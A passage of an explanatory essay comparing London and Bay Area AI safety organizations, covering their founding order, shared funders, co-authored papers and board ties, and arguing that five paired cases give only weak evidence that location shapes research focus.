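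The order in which groups started also matters. Apollo chose to focus on deception partly because METR was already testing for a wide range of other abilities. If Apollo had come first, METR might have had to specialise instead. Timing also helps explain the campaigners' different approaches. ControlAI began in 2023, when ChatGPT had already made politicians interested in AI, so it could go straight to Parliament. MIRI had more than twenty years of research behind it when it turned to campaigning, so a book and a fifty-page treaty were a natural way to start.

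AI safety organizations in London and the Bay Area share some of their funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports METR and MIRI as well as Apollo and CLTR. Dustin Moskovitz provided nearly all of Apollo's 2026 grant from that fund and gave MIRI $10 million the same year, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Funding crosses the Atlantic in both directions, since the British government's AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors.

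### Shared papers and people

London and Bay Area researchers read the same papers and often write them together. Apollo's *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), on how a developer could argue that its model is not dangerously deceptive, had co-authors from METR, Redwood and the AI Security Institute. Apollo and Redwood worked together on the December 2026 framework for how traits spread in training. METR and Apollo are both embedded evaluators at OpenAI.

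Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, now sits on Apollo's board and runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley. He testified to the Senate on the same day as Marius Hobbhahn and put the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Apollo had already planned to spend much of 2026 studying what happens when people hand important decisions to AI systems. A board member's opinions need not determine a company's research, but with a Berkeley director, Californian investors and a San Francisco office, Apollo is not a clear example of London's influence.

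### What five pairs can establish

In three of the five pairs, the London organisation seems to do more government work than its Bay Area counterpart, and the other two pairs show no clear difference. If either city had been equally likely to come out ahead in each of those three pairs, London would have done so in all three one time in eight. That would be weak evidence even from a random sample, which these pairs are not. Conjecture's founders also shaped ControlAI, so two of the three pairs are hardly independent of each other. Looking for several possible differences also makes it more likely that one will appear by chance.

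The comparison also depends on which organizations are paired. Pairing Apollo with Goodfire instead of METR would have made London seem to specialize in evaluation and San Francisco in interpretability. Pairing CLTR with any research group in Berkeley would have made London seem far more political.

At most, London seems to make it easier to do technical research and work with a national government from the same city. The evidence does not show that a founder with the same ideas and donors would have chosen a different research problem in Berkeley. Organisations that change cities could provide a better test. One is Resolution, whose founders moved to Berkeley from the AI Security Institute in London and kept most of their research questions. If their work gradually becomes more like their neighbours' than their former colleagues', location probably has some effect.
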